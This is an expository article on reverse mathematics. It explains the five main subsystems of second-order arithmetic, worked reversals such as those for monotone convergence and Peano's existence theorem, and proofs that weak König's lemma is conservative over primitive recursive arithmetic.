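Sanders does not conclude that the third-order versions are the correct ones, since they too represent mathematical objects in a particular way. The discrepancies arise with codes for continuous functions, while the coding of real numbers does not seem to cause them. Kohlenbach had already found a reason to be careful with codes for continuous functions, which is that having such a code means having a modulus of continuity, a rule that specifies how close two inputs must be for the outputs to be within a given distance. The ordinary definition of continuity does not supply that rule as part of the function.

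## Finding the axiom a theorem needs: proofs, reversals and separations

To find out which axioms a theorem needs, a logician first states the theorem in the language of second-order arithmetic and proves it in some subsystem, say one with characteristic axiom A. The logician then adds the theorem to RCA₀ and tries to derive A. Logicians call such a derivation a reversal. If it succeeds, the theorem needs A, because every system that contains RCA₀ and proves the theorem also proves A. If the attempt fails, a weaker axiom may be enough to prove the theorem, and the logician tries again with that axiom. Simpson describes this procedure in the section *The Role of Reverse Mathematics* of his 1988 paper, and reports that for many theorems it leads to a weakest natural subsystem.

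A failed attempt at a reversal is not enough to prove that none exists, which requires a model of RCA₀ in which the theorem is true and the axiom A is false. The model REC, whose sets are the computable ones, sometimes works, but other cases require models with more sets.

### Earlier versions of the method and the systems

Richard Dedekind anticipated the method in 1872, when he derived two convergence theorems from his principle of continuity for the real line and then derived the principle from the theorems. Friedman's 1974 talk at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Vancouver turned the search for such equivalences into a research program. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the talk already included all five main systems, and Friedman showed that Dedekind's theorems, stated for sequences of real numbers, are equivalent to the axioms of ACA₀.

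Most of the systems had a longer history, which Dean and Walsh (2016) traced in *The Prehistory of the Subsystems of Second-Order Arithmetic*. In 1918, before he sided with Brouwer, Weyl published a system much like ACA₀, in which a definition of a set of numbers could not refer to all sets of numbers. Logicians did not return to the subject until the mid-1950s. Hilbert and Bernays had formalized analysis in 1939 without an explicit comprehension axiom, relying on rules for introducing definitions. Dean and Walsh point out that comprehension adds far more strength than a definition normally would. Kreisel, Grigori Mints and Simpson described a system similar to RCA₀ in 1975 and considered adding weak König's lemma to it, but they did not conjecture the conservation theorem that Simpson later relied on.

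Dean and Walsh also explain why Friedman's use of unrestricted induction in 1974 was a poor fit for the program. Over RCA₀, induction for all formulas is equivalent to the principle that, for every formula and every number x, the numbers below x that satisfy the formula form a set. A base theory with full induction therefore includes set existence axioms that the method is supposed to detect.

### The five systems

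Each system in the following table proves everything the systems above it prove, and more. RCA₀ proves the theorems listed beside it. The theorems beside each of the other systems are equivalent over RCA₀ to that system's characteristic axiom, except that the known equivalence for the Cantor–Bendixson theorem uses ACA₀ as its base.

| System | Characteristic axiom | Informal meaning | Theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
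| RCA₀ | Recursive comprehension | Every set computable from given sets exists | Intermediate value theorem; the real numbers are uncountable |
| WKL₀ | Weak König's lemma | Every infinite binary tree has an infinite path | Heine–Borel theorem for sequences of intervals; Gödel's completeness theorem; every countable commutative ring has a prime ideal |
| ACA₀ | Arithmetical comprehension | Every set definable by quantifying over numbers only exists | Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem; every countable vector space has a basis; every countable commutative ring has a maximal ideal |
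| ATR₀ | Arithmetical transfinite recursion | One can repeat an arithmetical construction along any countable well-ordering | Any two countable well-orderings are comparable; every uncountable closed set has a perfect subset |
| Π¹₁-CA₀ | Π¹₁ comprehension | Every set definable by a formula "for every set X, …", with no other set quantifiers, exists | Every countable abelian group is the sum of a divisible and a reduced group; Cantor–Bendixson theorem (every closed set is the union of a perfect set and a countable set) |

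A well-ordering is a linear ordering with no infinite descending sequence, and a perfect set is a closed set with no isolated points. Gödel's completeness theorem states that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model.

*Set existence principles and closure conditions* (Eastaugh 2018) cites Simpson's estimate that hundreds of theorems belong to one of these five classes. The best-known exception is Ramsey's theorem for pairs, a statement about colourings of pairs of numbers. Most exceptions come from combinatorics, and few of the theorems studied so far in analysis or algebra are exceptions.

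### A reversal to ACA₀: the monotone convergence theorem

The monotone convergence theorem states that every bounded increasing sequence of real numbers has a limit. To prove it in ACA₀, let the sequence lie between 0 and 1, and for each k let qₖ be the largest multiple of 2⁻ᵏ that some term reaches or exceeds. All later values qₖ₊₁, qₖ₊₂, … lie between qₖ and qₖ + 2⁻ᵏ, so the sequence q₀, q₁, q₂, … codes a real number, which is the limit. The definition of qₖ depends on whether some term reaches a given value. In general no algorithm can decide this, but arithmetical comprehension still permits the definition.

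The reversal uses a Specker sequence, which like Specker's original has no computable limit. Number all computer programs 1, 2, 3, … and let K be the set of numbers n such that program n halts on input n. Alan Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no algorithm decides which numbers belong to K. At stage k, run each of the first k programs on its own number for k steps, and let cₖ be the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over the programs n that have halted. The sequence c₁, c₂, c₃, … is computable, never decreases, and never exceeds ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1.

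By the monotone convergence theorem, the sequence has a limit c. Given c, one can find out whether program n halts:

1. Search for a stage k at which c − cₖ is less than 2⁻ⁿ. The search succeeds because the sequence converges to c.
2. Check whether program n has halted by stage k. If it has, n belongs to K.
3. If it has not, it never will. Halting later would add 2⁻ⁿ to the sum, so c would be at least cₖ + 2⁻ⁿ.

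Suppose that only programs 2 and 5 among the first ten ever halt, after 3 and 10 steps. Then c₃ to c₉ are all ¼, and c₁₀ is ¼ + 1/32. To decide whether program 5 halts, one needs a stage k at which c − cₖ is less than 1/32. The first such stage is 10, because the sum still has at least 1/32 to grow at stage 9, but after stage 10 only programs beyond the tenth can add to it, and they add at most 1/1024.

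This argument works in RCA₀. Recursive comprehension gives the sequence, and the theorem gives its limit. K is computable from the limit, so recursive comprehension also gives K. The same argument works with any other Σ⁰₁ formula in place of "program n halts", so every Σ⁰₁ formula defines a set.

We obtain the rest of arithmetical comprehension by dealing with one quantifier at a time. For example, suppose we want the set of all n for which "there is an x such that for every y, θ(n, x, y)" holds, where a calculation can decide θ. We first form the set Y of all pairs (n, x) for which some y makes θ false, which we can do because this condition is Σ⁰₁. The original formula then holds for n exactly when some pair (n, x) is not in Y. This condition is Σ⁰₁ with Y as a parameter, so the same argument gives the set it defines. For this reason, Kołodziejczyk (2023), in *A quantifier elimination theorem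 for Weak König's Lemma*, can define ACA₀ as RCA₀ with the axiom that every set X has a Turing jump, the halting problem for programs that can look up which numbers belong to X.

### Weak König's lemma on two trees

A binary tree is a set of finite words in the digits 0 and 1 that contains every initial segment of each of its words. A path is an infinite sequence of digits whose initial segments all belong to the tree. Weak König's lemma states that every binary tree with infinitely many words has a path.

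The first example is the tree of binary words in which no block of digits occurs twice in a row. It contains the empty word, 0, 1, 01, 10, 010 and 101. Adding a digit to 010 gives either 0100, which repeats 0, or 0101, which repeats 01. The same is true of 101 with the digits exchanged. The tree therefore has only these seven words and no infinite path.

Unlike the first tree, the second allows a block to occur twice in a row, but no word may contain an overlap, which is a pattern *axaxa* where *a* is a digit and *x* is a possibly empty word, as in 000 or 01010. This tree has 2, 4, 6, 10 and 14 words of lengths 1 to 5, and it is infinite. One path is built by starting with 0 and repeatedly appending a copy of the current word with 0s and 1s exchanged. This gives 01, 0110, 01101001 and so on, which are initial segments of the Thue–Morse sequence. Axel Thue proved that the sequence contains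 no overlap, so all its initial segments are in the tree. Since the sequence is computable, recursive comprehension is enough to show that it exists, and this particular tree does not require weak König's lemma.

Without knowing the sequence in advance, one could easily get stuck. The word 100100 contains no overlap, but adding 0 produces the overlap 000, and adding 1 produces 1001001, which is an overlap with *a* = 1 and *x* = 00. To build a path in an arbitrary infinite tree, one must always move to a word that has infinitely many extensions in the tree. As Kołodziejczyk notes, ACA₀ proves that the set of all such words exists. One can then find a path by adding 0 whenever the resulting word is in this set and 1 otherwise, so ACA₀ proves weak König's lemma. This procedure gives the leftmost path, whereas the lemma asserts only that a path exists.

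Restricting the digits to 0 and 1 weakens König's lemma considerably. The original lemma, which Dénes König published in 1927, applies to trees whose words may contain any natural numbers, as long as each word has only finitely many one-step extensions. It is equivalent to the axioms of ACA₀, even for trees in which no word has more than two such extensions. The proof that it implies those axioms uses a tree of words s₁s₂…sₖ in which each entry sₙ is either the exact number of steps after which program n halts on input n, or 0, with 0 allowed only if program n has not halted within k steps. A computer can check whether a word meets these conditions. The tree has words of every length, so König's lemma gives a path. On the path, sₙ is 0 exactly when program n never halts, so K is computable from the path. With only two digits, an entry could not record the halting time, so a path could wrongly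 label a program as halting and no finite amount of checking would expose the error.

### A computable tree without a computable path

In 1952 the American logician Stephen Kleene constructed an infinite computable binary tree with no computable path. The version here uses two sets of numbers, A and B. The set A contains every n for which program n halts with output 0 on input n, and B contains every n for which it halts with output 1. A set separates A from B if it contains every member of A and no member of B.

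No computable set separates A from B. Suppose that program e computes such a set, giving output 1 for members and 0 for non-members, and run it on its own number e. If the output is 0, then e is in A and therefore in the set, so the output should have been 1. If the output is 1, then e is in B and therefore outside the set, so the output should have been 0.

The Kleene tree consists of the words s₁s₂…sₖ that agree with everything one can learn about A and B in k steps. The digit sₙ must be 1 if program n has halted with output 0 by then, and 0 if it has halted with output 1. All other digits can be either 0 or 1, so there are words of every length. A path defines a set that separates A from B, so no path is computable. In the model REC, the tree exists and is infinite but has no path. RCA₀ therefore does not prove weak König's lemma.

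Dean and Walsh report that Kleene found the result while studying Brouwer's intuitionism. He wanted to know whether Brouwer's fan theorem, a principle about trees that is classically equivalent to König's lemma, is compatible with the assumption that all infinite sequences are computable. In place of A and B, he used the provable and refutable sentences of a theory such as first-order arithmetic.

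Over RCA₀, weak König's lemma is equivalent to the following separation principle. If no number satisfies both of two Σ⁰₁ formulas, some set contains every number satisfying the first and none satisfying the second. The construction of the Kleene tree shows how to derive the principle from the lemma. For the converse, take any infinite binary tree. Put a word *w* in the first class if the extensions of *w*0 die out at some length at which *w*1 still has extensions, and in the second class if the reverse happens. Given a set that separates the two classes, start from the empty word and keep adding digits, 1 if the current word is in the set and 0 if it is not. This never leads to a dead end, because when only one of the two continuations has extensions of every length, the rule selects that one.

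### A failed reversal: differential equations

Simpson's main example of the procedure is the existence theorem for ordinary differential equations, which Giuseppe Peano proved in 1890. It states that if f is continuous near (0, 0), then the equation y′ = f(x, y) has a solution y(x) with y(0) = 0 on some interval around 0. There may be more than one solution. For instance, y = 0 and y = x³ both solve y′ = 3y^(2/3).

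The textbook proof approximates a solution by polygons. It divides the interval into n equal steps, computes f at the start of each step, and follows a straight line with that slope until the next. As n increases, the polygons satisfy the equation more and more closely, but they need not converge, since they may alternate between approximating different solutions. The proof therefore uses the Ascoli lemma, which states that a sequence of functions has a uniformly convergent subsequence if the functions share common bounds and a single modulus of continuity. The limit of such a subsequence of polygons solves the equation.

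With some effort, one can prove the Ascoli lemma in ACA₀, and Peano's theorem follows. Simpson then tried to derive the axioms of ACA₀ from each. The lemma implies them, because applying it to the constant functions with values c₁, c₂, c₃, … from the Specker sequence gives a convergent subsequence with limit c, and from c one obtains K. He could not derive them from Peano's theorem, so he looked for a proof of the theorem in WKL₀ and found one, which he describes as much more difficult than the textbook proof. Simpson (1984) showed in *Which set existence axioms are needed to prove the Cauchy/Peano theorem* that Peano's theorem is equivalent to weak König's lemma over RCA₀.

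A tree might replace the convergent subsequence as follows. Each binary word encodes approximate values of a possible solution at finitely many points, with longer words giving more points and greater accuracy. The tree contains the word if these values satisfy the equation to within the error that this accuracy allows. Polygons with sufficiently short steps provide words of every length, so the tree is infinite. A path encodes a function that satisfies the equation to within every error bound, and therefore exactly. This gives a solution without determining which polygons converge.

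Tanaka (1995), in *A non-standard proof of the Peano existence theorem in WKL0*, gave another proof, which takes infinitely small steps. It uses a theorem about countable models of WKL₀ that contain further numbers beyond the ordinary 0, 1, 2, …. Every such model is isomorphic to a proper initial part of itself, so one can regard it as sitting inside a larger copy. The larger copy contains a number p that exceeds every number of the original model. Tanaka divides the interval from 0 to 1 into 2ᵖ steps and follows a single polygon:

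- y(0) = 0
- y((i + 1)/2ᵖ) = y(i/2ᵖ) + 2⁻ᵖ × f(i/2ᵖ, y(i/2ᵖ))

Restricting the values to the accuracy available in the original model gives a solution in that model. No subsequence is needed, because the steps are already infinitely small relative to the original model.

The reversal from Peano's theorem to weak König's lemma requires an equation whose every solution encodes a separating set. Oliver Aberth in 1971, and Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards in 1979, had already studied how existence theorems for differential equations can fail when solutions must be computable. One way to build a suitable equation is to reserve a short interval of x-values for each number n, with the intervals shrinking towards 0. At the start of each interval, a solution at height 0 can stay there, rise or fall, and any solution that departs even slightly from 0 reaches a fixed distance from it. If we find at stage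 k that n is in A, we add about 2⁻ᵏ to f, which forces every solution upwards. If we find that n is in B, we subtract a similar amount, which forces every solution downwards. Over the rest of the interval, all solutions return to 0.

The function f is computable even though n may turn up very late, because a late discovery changes f very little. One obtains a separating set from a solution by checking on each interval whether the solution has risen. If n is in neither A nor B, either answer will do. A solution defined only near 0 covers all but finitely many of the intervals, and one can settle the remaining numbers separately.

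Proving that a particular solution exists takes stronger axioms. William Osgood proved in 1898 that there is a largest solution, and Simpson showed that this theorem is equivalent to ACA₀. In the example y′ = 3y^(2/3), the largest solution to the right of 0 is x³. Proving that there is a largest solution, rather than just some solution, is like proving that a tree has a leftmost path, rather than just some path.

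In algebra, too, the usual proof can use stronger axioms than the theorem needs. An ideal of a ring is a subset that behaves like the multiples of a fixed integer. Textbooks often obtain a prime ideal by constructing a maximal one, since every maximal ideal is prime. But proving that maximal ideals exist requires ACA₀, while WKL₀ is enough to prove that prime ideals exist.

The failed attempt to reverse Peano's theorem helped Hilbert's program more than a successful one would have, because it led Simpson to a proof in WKL₀. He could then call the theorem finitistically reducible, meaning provable in a system conservative over PRA for Π⁰₁ sentences. He credits reverse mathematics with a "negative yet valuable heuristic role" in finding such theorems. Logicians also discovered WKL₀ through reverse mathematics, as a candidate for the weakest system that proves certain theorems.

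### Separating WKL₀ from ACA₀

Peano's theorem does not imply the axioms of ACA₀, because WKL₀ proves the theorem but not those axioms. Showing that WKL₀ does not prove them requires a model of WKL₀ that does not contain K. REC is too small because it contains no path through the Kleene tree. One must add enough paths to make weak König's lemma true, without adding any from which K is computable.

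Dean and Walsh recount results about how complicated such paths must be. By the 1950s logicians knew that every infinite computable binary tree has a path computable from K. In 1960 Joseph Shoenfield showed that this path can be chosen so that K is not computable from it. Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare strengthened this in 1972 to the low basis theorem, which states that every infinite computable binary tree has a low path. A set is low if the halting problem for programs that can consult it is computable from K. K is not computable from any low set, because otherwise the halting problem for programs that can consult K would be computable from K, which Turing's argument rules out.

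To construct a low path, we go through all programs that can consult a path and settle in turn whether each one halts. For program n, we proceed as follows:

1. From the current tree, select the words *w* such that program n, running on input n and consulting only the digits of *w*, does not halt within as many steps as *w* has digits. These words form a smaller tree.
2. If the smaller tree is infinite, continue with it. Program n then never halts, whichever path through this tree we end up with.
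3. If the smaller tree is finite, keep the current one. Program n then halts on every path, because every path eventually leaves the smaller tree.

At least one path P remains in all the trees. A tree is finite exactly when there is a length at which it has no words. This is a Σ⁰₁ condition, so a program that can consult K can determine which case applies at each stage. It can therefore determine which programs halt when they consult P, which means that P is low.

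To build the model, one repeats the construction for trees computable from the paths already chosen, keeping all the chosen paths together low at each stage. The model contains every set computable from finitely many of these paths. Weak König's lemma is true in it because each tree in the model eventually receives a path. Every set in the model is low, so K is missing and arithmetical comprehension is false. The monotone convergence theorem is also false, because the Specker sequence has no limit in the model. Friedman used WKL₀ in 1974 to illustrate that it takes much less to prove that a complicated set exists than to define one.

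### What a reversal shows

According to Simpson, a reversal shows which set existence axioms a theorem needs. Most researchers in the field describe their work this way, and the description clearly fits many cases. For example, Gödel's completeness theorem implies weak König's lemma, which is false if only computable sets exist, so every proof of the theorem relies on some principle that yields non-computable sets.

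It is hard to say what counts as a set existence axiom. Restricting the term to comprehension axioms would exclude the characteristic axioms of ATR₀ and WKL₀, which have another form. Eastaugh cites a proof by Dean and Walsh that weak König's lemma is not equivalent to any comprehension scheme. Dean and Walsh also object to including every sentence of the form "for every set X there is a set Y such that …", because any sentence can be put in this form with a trivial change of wording.

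Some reversals do not seem to concern the existence of sets. If one colours all natural numbers with finitely many colours, infinitely many numbers have the same colour. The set of numbers with that colour is computable from the colouring, so the theorem requires no new set. But it does require more induction than RCA₀ provides, and Jeffry Hirst showed in 1987 that it is equivalent to a principle of this kind. Simpson showed that a version of Hilbert's basis theorem, a result in algebra, is equivalent to a statement that denies the existence of a set, namely an infinite descending sequence in a certain computable ordering.

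Denis Hirschfeldt proposed in 2014 that a reversal reveals a theorem's "combinatorial core", the combinatorial principle that underlies every proof of the theorem, even proofs that never mention it. Eastaugh illustrates this in the 2026 overview with Lindenbaum's lemma, which states that every consistent set of sentences can be extended to a consistent set that decides every sentence of the language. To prove the lemma, one lists the sentences and lets each binary word represent a series of decisions, with 1 for accepting a sentence and 0 for accepting its negation. A word is kept if no proof up to the length of the word derives a contradiction from the original set and these decisions. The kept words form a tree, which is infinite because the original set is consistent, and an infinite path through it gives the desired extension. The core of the lemma is therefore weak König's lemma. This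 reading fits the analysis of Peano's theorem well, since it explains why a proof can avoid the Ascoli lemma but still needs some argument about trees. However, over RCA₀ all theorems equivalent to weak König's lemma imply one another, so choosing the statement about trees as the core also requires a judgement about which of them is most basic.

In *Set existence principles and closure conditions*, Eastaugh argues that set existence principles are closure conditions on the collection of all sets of natural numbers. A closure condition states that if the collection contains certain sets, it also contains others related to them in a specified way. In a model of RCA₀ with the ordinary natural numbers, the collection contains every set computable from its members. WKL₀ adds that if an infinite binary tree belongs to the collection, so does at least one path through it, and ACA₀ adds that the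 Turing jump of every member belongs to it. This account covers weak König's lemma as naturally as comprehension. Eastaugh concedes that weak König's lemma is a set existence principle only in a conditional sense, because other axioms must supply the trees. He also excludes statements that refer only to numbers, so the account does not explain reversals to induction principles.

Dean and Walsh suggest, more modestly, that reversals matter because the systems already matter for other reasons. For instance, proving a theorem equivalent to the axioms of ACA₀ shows that someone with Weyl's outlook of 1918 can accept it. They think WKL₀, however, marks the boundary between mathematics that is compatible with every set being computable and mathematics that is not, and has no philosophical standpoint of its own. Simpson's claim that WKL₀ partially realizes Hilbert's program would give it one, but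 neither a reversal nor the models above can establish that claim. REC and the model made of low sets contain the same natural numbers, so the same sentences that refer only to numbers are true in both. To find out whether weak König's lemma proves any new sentences of that kind, one must compare models whose numbers may be non-standard or transform the proofs themselves.

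## Proving that weak König's lemma adds no new finitary theorems

In 1976 Friedman announced that WKL₀ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences. This means that if WKL₀ proves that for every x there is a y such that A(x, y), where A is a relation that a calculation can settle for each pair of numbers, then PRA proves A(x, f(x)) for some primitive recursive function f. PRA has no quantifiers, so its version of the sentence names a function that finds y.

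Π⁰₁ sentences are the special case in which A does not depend on y. In particular, if WKL₀ proved 0 = 1, then PRA would prove it too, so WKL₀ is consistent if PRA is. Simpson bases his partial realization of Hilbert's program on this theorem.

### Adding paths without changing the numbers

In an unpublished note of 1977, Leo Harrington showed that RCA₀ proves every Π¹₁ sentence that WKL₀ proves. Kołodziejczyk also credits Ratajczyk, who found the result independently in the 1980s.

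The argument follows what *The reverse mathematics of the pigeonhole hierarchy* (2024) describes as the standard pattern. Suppose that RCA₀ does not prove the sentence "for every set X, B(X)", where B quantifies over numbers only. By Gödel's completeness theorem, RCA₀ then has a countable model M containing a set A for which B(A) is false. One adds sets to M, without changing its numbers, until weak König's lemma is true. B(A) is still false, because its truth depends only on A and the numbers. Hence WKL₀ does not prove the sentence either.

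If the sentence is true of the ordinary numbers, M must also contain nonstandard numbers, which are greater than each of 0, 1, 2, and so on. Because of these numbers, adding a path carelessly can destroy Σ⁰₁ induction. Since M is countable, we can choose numbers s₁ < s₂ < s₃ < …, one for each ordinary positive number, that eventually exceed every number of M. Let P be the set of all these numbers. P has only finitely many members up to any given number of M, so M contains all its initial segments, and P is a path through the tree of all binary words. The statement "P has at least n members" is true for every ordinary n and false for every nonstandard n. It therefore holds for 0, and for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, but not for every n in M. The statement is Σ⁰₁, so M would no longer satisfy Σ⁰₁ induction with P added.

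Harrington avoided such paths by forcing, a technique that Paul Cohen had invented for set theory. Here it means replacing the tree by smaller and smaller infinite trees, each of which settles more facts about the path. Let T be an infinite tree in M. A Σ⁰₁ formula about a path can be thought of as a series of tests, numbered 0, 1, 2, …, where the path passes test n if one of its initial segments does. For any number b of M, we can settle all the tests below b as follows:

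1. For each set S of numbers below b, let T(S) consist of the words in T that have no initial segment passing a test in S.
2. Among the sets S for which T(S) is infinite, choose one with as many members as possible. At least one such S exists, because the empty set leaves T unchanged. Σ⁰₁ induction in M guarantees that there is a largest one, since "T(S) is finite" is a Σ⁰₁ condition.
3. Continue with T(S). A path through this tree fails every test in S. It passes every other test n below b, because excluding n as well would leave only a finite tree, so there is a length at which every word in T(S) has already passed test n.

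Suppose, for instance, that T contains all binary words, and that a word passes test 0 if it contains 11, test 1 if it contains 00, and test 2 if it contains 01. Excluding all three patterns leaves only the empty word, 0, 1 and 10. Excluding only 11 and 00 leaves the words whose digits alternate, and these come in every length. Every alternating word of length 3 contains 01, so any path through the tree of alternating words fails tests 0 and 1 and passes test 2.

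The path passes exactly the tests below b that are outside S. M already contains a number that codes S, so induction in M applies to the tests the path passes. The construction must settle all b tests together because b may be nonstandard. A construction from outside M has only the ordinary steps 1, 2, 3, …, so it would never get through a nonstandard number of tests one by one.

Because M is countable, we can list all pairs of a Σ⁰₁ formula and a number b and handle them in turn. Some of the tests concern single digits of the path, so only one path P remains in the end. We add P to M, together with every set computable from P and the sets of M. This gives a larger model of RCA₀ with the same numbers. We repeat this for other trees, ordering them so that every tree that ever appears gets a path. The union of all these models is a model of WKL₀. Σ⁰₁ induction holds in it because each formula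 mentions only finitely many sets, which all belong to one of the models in the sequence.

An appendix to *Conservation theorems for the Cohesiveness Principle* (Belanger 2022) gives a variant of this proof based on the low paths that separated WKL₀ from ACA₀. It uses a path for which the answers to at most 2ⁿ questions about the halting problem of M decide the first n tests. The questions are whether T(S) is finite for each set S of these tests, so they can all be written down in advance. This is enough to preserve Σ⁰₁ induction. The whole construction takes place within M, so M need not be countable, and an arithmetical formula defines the path.

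### From induction to primitive recursion

Harrington's theorem reduces the problem to RCA₀, which is still stronger than PRA. The first-order part of RCA₀ is IΣ₁, which has the basic axioms of arithmetic and Σ⁰₁ induction but no sets. Indeed, any model of IΣ₁ becomes a model of RCA₀ if we add the sets that are computable in the sense of the model. Around 1970 Charles Parsons proved that IΣ₁ is conservative over PRA for Π⁰₂ sentences.

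The main idea is that a proof by induction that something exists gives a recursion for finding it. Suppose we prove by induction that for every n there is a y with A(n, y). The first part of the proof gives some y₀ with A(0, y₀). The induction step gives a function g that turns any suitable y for n into a suitable one for n + 1. We can therefore define f by

- f(0) = y₀
- f(n + 1) = g(n, f(n))

and A(n, f(n)) holds for every n. If g is primitive recursive, so is f. The proof that every n has a power 2ⁿ, for example, starts from y₀ = 1 and uses doubling for g.

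A complete proof of Parsons's theorem must also deal with inductions whose premises are still only assumptions, so that no function g is available yet. Ferreira (2005), in *A Simple Proof of Parsons' Theorem*, handles them with a version of Herbrand's theorem. In its simplest form, Herbrand's theorem applies to theories whose axioms are all universal statements. If such a theory proves that for every x there is a y with A(x, y), then there is a finite list of terms in its language, at least one of which gives a suitable y for each x. In PRA the terms denote primitive recursive functions, and taking the first one that works is also primitive recursive, so a single function is enough.

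The restriction to Π⁰₂ sentences is necessary. RCA₀ proves the principle of bounded collection, which states that if every x up to a has a y with A(x, y), then there is a z such that every x up to a has such a y no greater than z. Ferreira and Ferreira point out in *Harrington's Conservation Theorem Redone* that a second-order version of PRA does not prove this principle. Its premise is a Π⁰₂-like condition, so the principle is not itself a Π⁰₂ sentence.

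Every Π⁰₂ sentence is also Π¹₁, since it has no set quantifiers. Harrington's theorem therefore implies that RCA₀ proves any Π⁰₂ sentence that WKL₀ proves, and Parsons's theorem implies that PRA proves it too.

### Cutting off a nonstandard model

Another proof turns a model of PRA directly into a model of WKL₀ by removing its larger numbers. The Ackermann function π shows how this works. Let M be a nonstandard model in which all true sentences of arithmetic hold, let b be one of its nonstandard numbers, and let c be π(b, b). Every primitive recursive function f stays below some row π(k, x), where k is an ordinary number and therefore less than b, so f(b) < π(k, b) < c. If some initial segment of M contains b but not c, and its elements are the numbers of a model of WKL₀, then π(b, b) has no value in that model. WKL₀ therefore does not prove that the Ackermann function always has a value.

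The numbers that remain must form a cut. A cut in M is an initial part I of its numbers that leaves some out and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. The ordinary numbers are one example. A cut has no greatest member, and the rest of M has no least member.

Most cuts do not give models of WKL₀. *The proof-theoretic strength of Ramsey's theorem for pairs and two colors* (Patey and Yokoyama, 2016) defines a cut I of M to be semiregular if, for every finite set X of M (one coded by a number of M) whose size belongs to I, the members of X that lie in I have an upper bound in I.

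The cut consisting of all numbers less than some ordinary multiple of a nonstandard number b is not semiregular. The set X = {b, 2b, 3b, …, b × b} has b members, and b is in the cut, but the members of X that lie in the cut are the ordinary multiples of b, which have no upper bound there. The cut consisting of the ordinary numbers is semiregular, because a set with an ordinary number of members contains only finitely many ordinary numbers.

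Given a semiregular cut I, we take the numbers in I as the numbers of the new model. Its sets are the parts of finite sets of M that lie in I. We can then check the axioms of WKL₀:

- **Σ⁰₁ induction.** Consider the formula "there is a y such that θ(n, y)" and a number a in I. For each n below a, find the least suitable y in M, if there is one below some fixed number outside I. The resulting set has at most a members, so those in I have an upper bound d in I. For n below a, the formula is therefore true in I exactly when there is a suitable y up to d. This is a condition that a finite search can settle, so induction in M applies to it.
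- **Recursive comprehension.** Membership in a computable set depends on which of two searches succeeds. We run both searches in M up to some number outside I, and put n in the set if the first search succeeds before the second. For n in I, one of them succeeds within I, so the outcome is correct.
- **Weak König's lemma.** An infinite tree in the new model is the part in I of some finite set T of M. For every length in I, T contains a word of that length together with all its initial segments. Induction in M implies that this cannot stop being true exactly where I ends, so T also contains such a word longer than every number in I. The digits of this word at positions in I form an infinite path.

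The path in the last case is part of a single finite word of M, and finding it requires no forcing. Patey and Yokoyama also cite the converse, that any cut that gives a model of WKL₀ in this way is semiregular.

It remains to find a semiregular cut between b and c. We call the interval from x to y long if f(x) < y for every primitive recursive function f. The interval from b to c is long. We list the finite sets of M so that each occurs infinitely often. At each stage we have a long interval from x to y and the next set E on the list. If E has at most x members, they divide the interval into at most x + 1 pieces, at least one of which is long. If none were long, there would be a single ordinary number k such that each piece runs from some u to at most π(k, u). One could then get from x to y by applying the k-th row of the Ackermann function at most x + 1 times. But repeating a primitive recursive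 function x + 1 times gives another primitive recursive function of x, so the interval from x to y would not be long. We continue with a slightly smaller interval strictly inside the long piece, so that it contains no member of E.

The left endpoints keep increasing, and I consists of all numbers below at least one of them, so that I contains b but not c. If the number of members of E belongs to I, then E is eventually processed at a stage where the left endpoint is large enough, and after that the current interval contains no member of E. The members of E in I therefore have an upper bound in I, so I is semiregular.

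To prove the full conservation theorem, suppose that PRA does not prove that every x has a y with A(x, y). Then some model of PRA contains a number b with no such y. This model may not contain a number c greater than f(b) for every primitive recursive f, but a large enough number satisfies any finitely many of these conditions. Any contradiction would follow from finitely many of them, so by the completeness theorem some countable model contains both b and such a c. Gao (2016), in *WKL0 and Finitistic Reductionism*, then finds a semiregular cut between b and c. The resulting model of WKL₀ still has no y with A(b, y), so WKL₀ does not prove the sentence.

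### A proof for finitists

Someone who doubts infinite sets has no reason to accept either of these arguments, because both construct infinite models in infinitely many steps. But the conservation theorem is about finite strings. It states that for every proof of a Π⁰₂ sentence in WKL₀ there is a proof of the same sentence in PRA. The theorem is also a Π⁰₂ sentence, so it has finitary content if a finitary function computes the second proof from the first.

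A finitist could search for a PRA proof of any single theorem and check it once it was found, but cannot rely on the infinitary arguments to know beforehand that the search will succeed. Pakhomov (2026), in *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀*, accordingly attributes the importance of WKL₀ for Hilbert's program to the finitary proof of conservation, and not just to the fact that conservation holds.

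Wilfried Sieg gave such a proof in 1985. He described a primitive recursive procedure that turns any WKL₀ proof of a Π⁰₂ sentence into a PRA proof of the same sentence. Simpson notes that PRA itself proves that the procedure works. Sieg wrote in the abstract of *Fragments of arithmetic*, reproduced by PhilArchive, that results of this kind provide "a direct finitist justification" of the mathematics that can be formalized in such systems.

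According to Pakhomov, the procedure combines three techniques. Cut elimination, which Gentzen introduced in the 1930s, removes complicated lemmas from a proof. (A "cut" here is the use of a lemma, not a cut in a model.) Herbrand analysis extracts terms for the numbers whose existence the proof asserts. Majorization replaces functions with larger ones that are easier to control, so that a bound no longer depends on the choice of a path.

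Ferreira and Ferreira use similar ideas to prove Harrington's theorem without forcing, and their proof makes it easier to see why weak König's lemma is dispensable. They replace the lemma with an equivalent principle about bounds. If F has only bounded quantifiers and for every set X there is a number x with F(X, x), then there is a single number w such that every X has such an x no greater than w. For example, every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s contains a block that occurs twice in a row, and the first four digits always contain one.

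After cut elimination, a proof in WKL₀ of a Π¹₁ sentence contains no set quantifiers, and its remaining lemmas are at most Σ⁰₁. Ferreira and Ferreira work through such a proof from its starting points. Whenever it establishes that some x satisfies F(X, x) for an arbitrary set X, they show that RCA₀ already proves a bound on x that works for every X. For example, suppose the proof uses induction to pass from a witness for n to a witness for n + 1, and v bounds the witnesses for n. For each possible witness up to v, there is a bound on the next witness that works for every X. Bounded collection combines these into one bound, and Σ⁰₁ induction extends the argument to every n. The principle about bounds therefore adds nothing to what RCA₀ already proves. RCA₀ can handle the quantifier over all sets because a bounded condition depends only on an initial segment of X, and there are only finitely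 many binary words of any given length.

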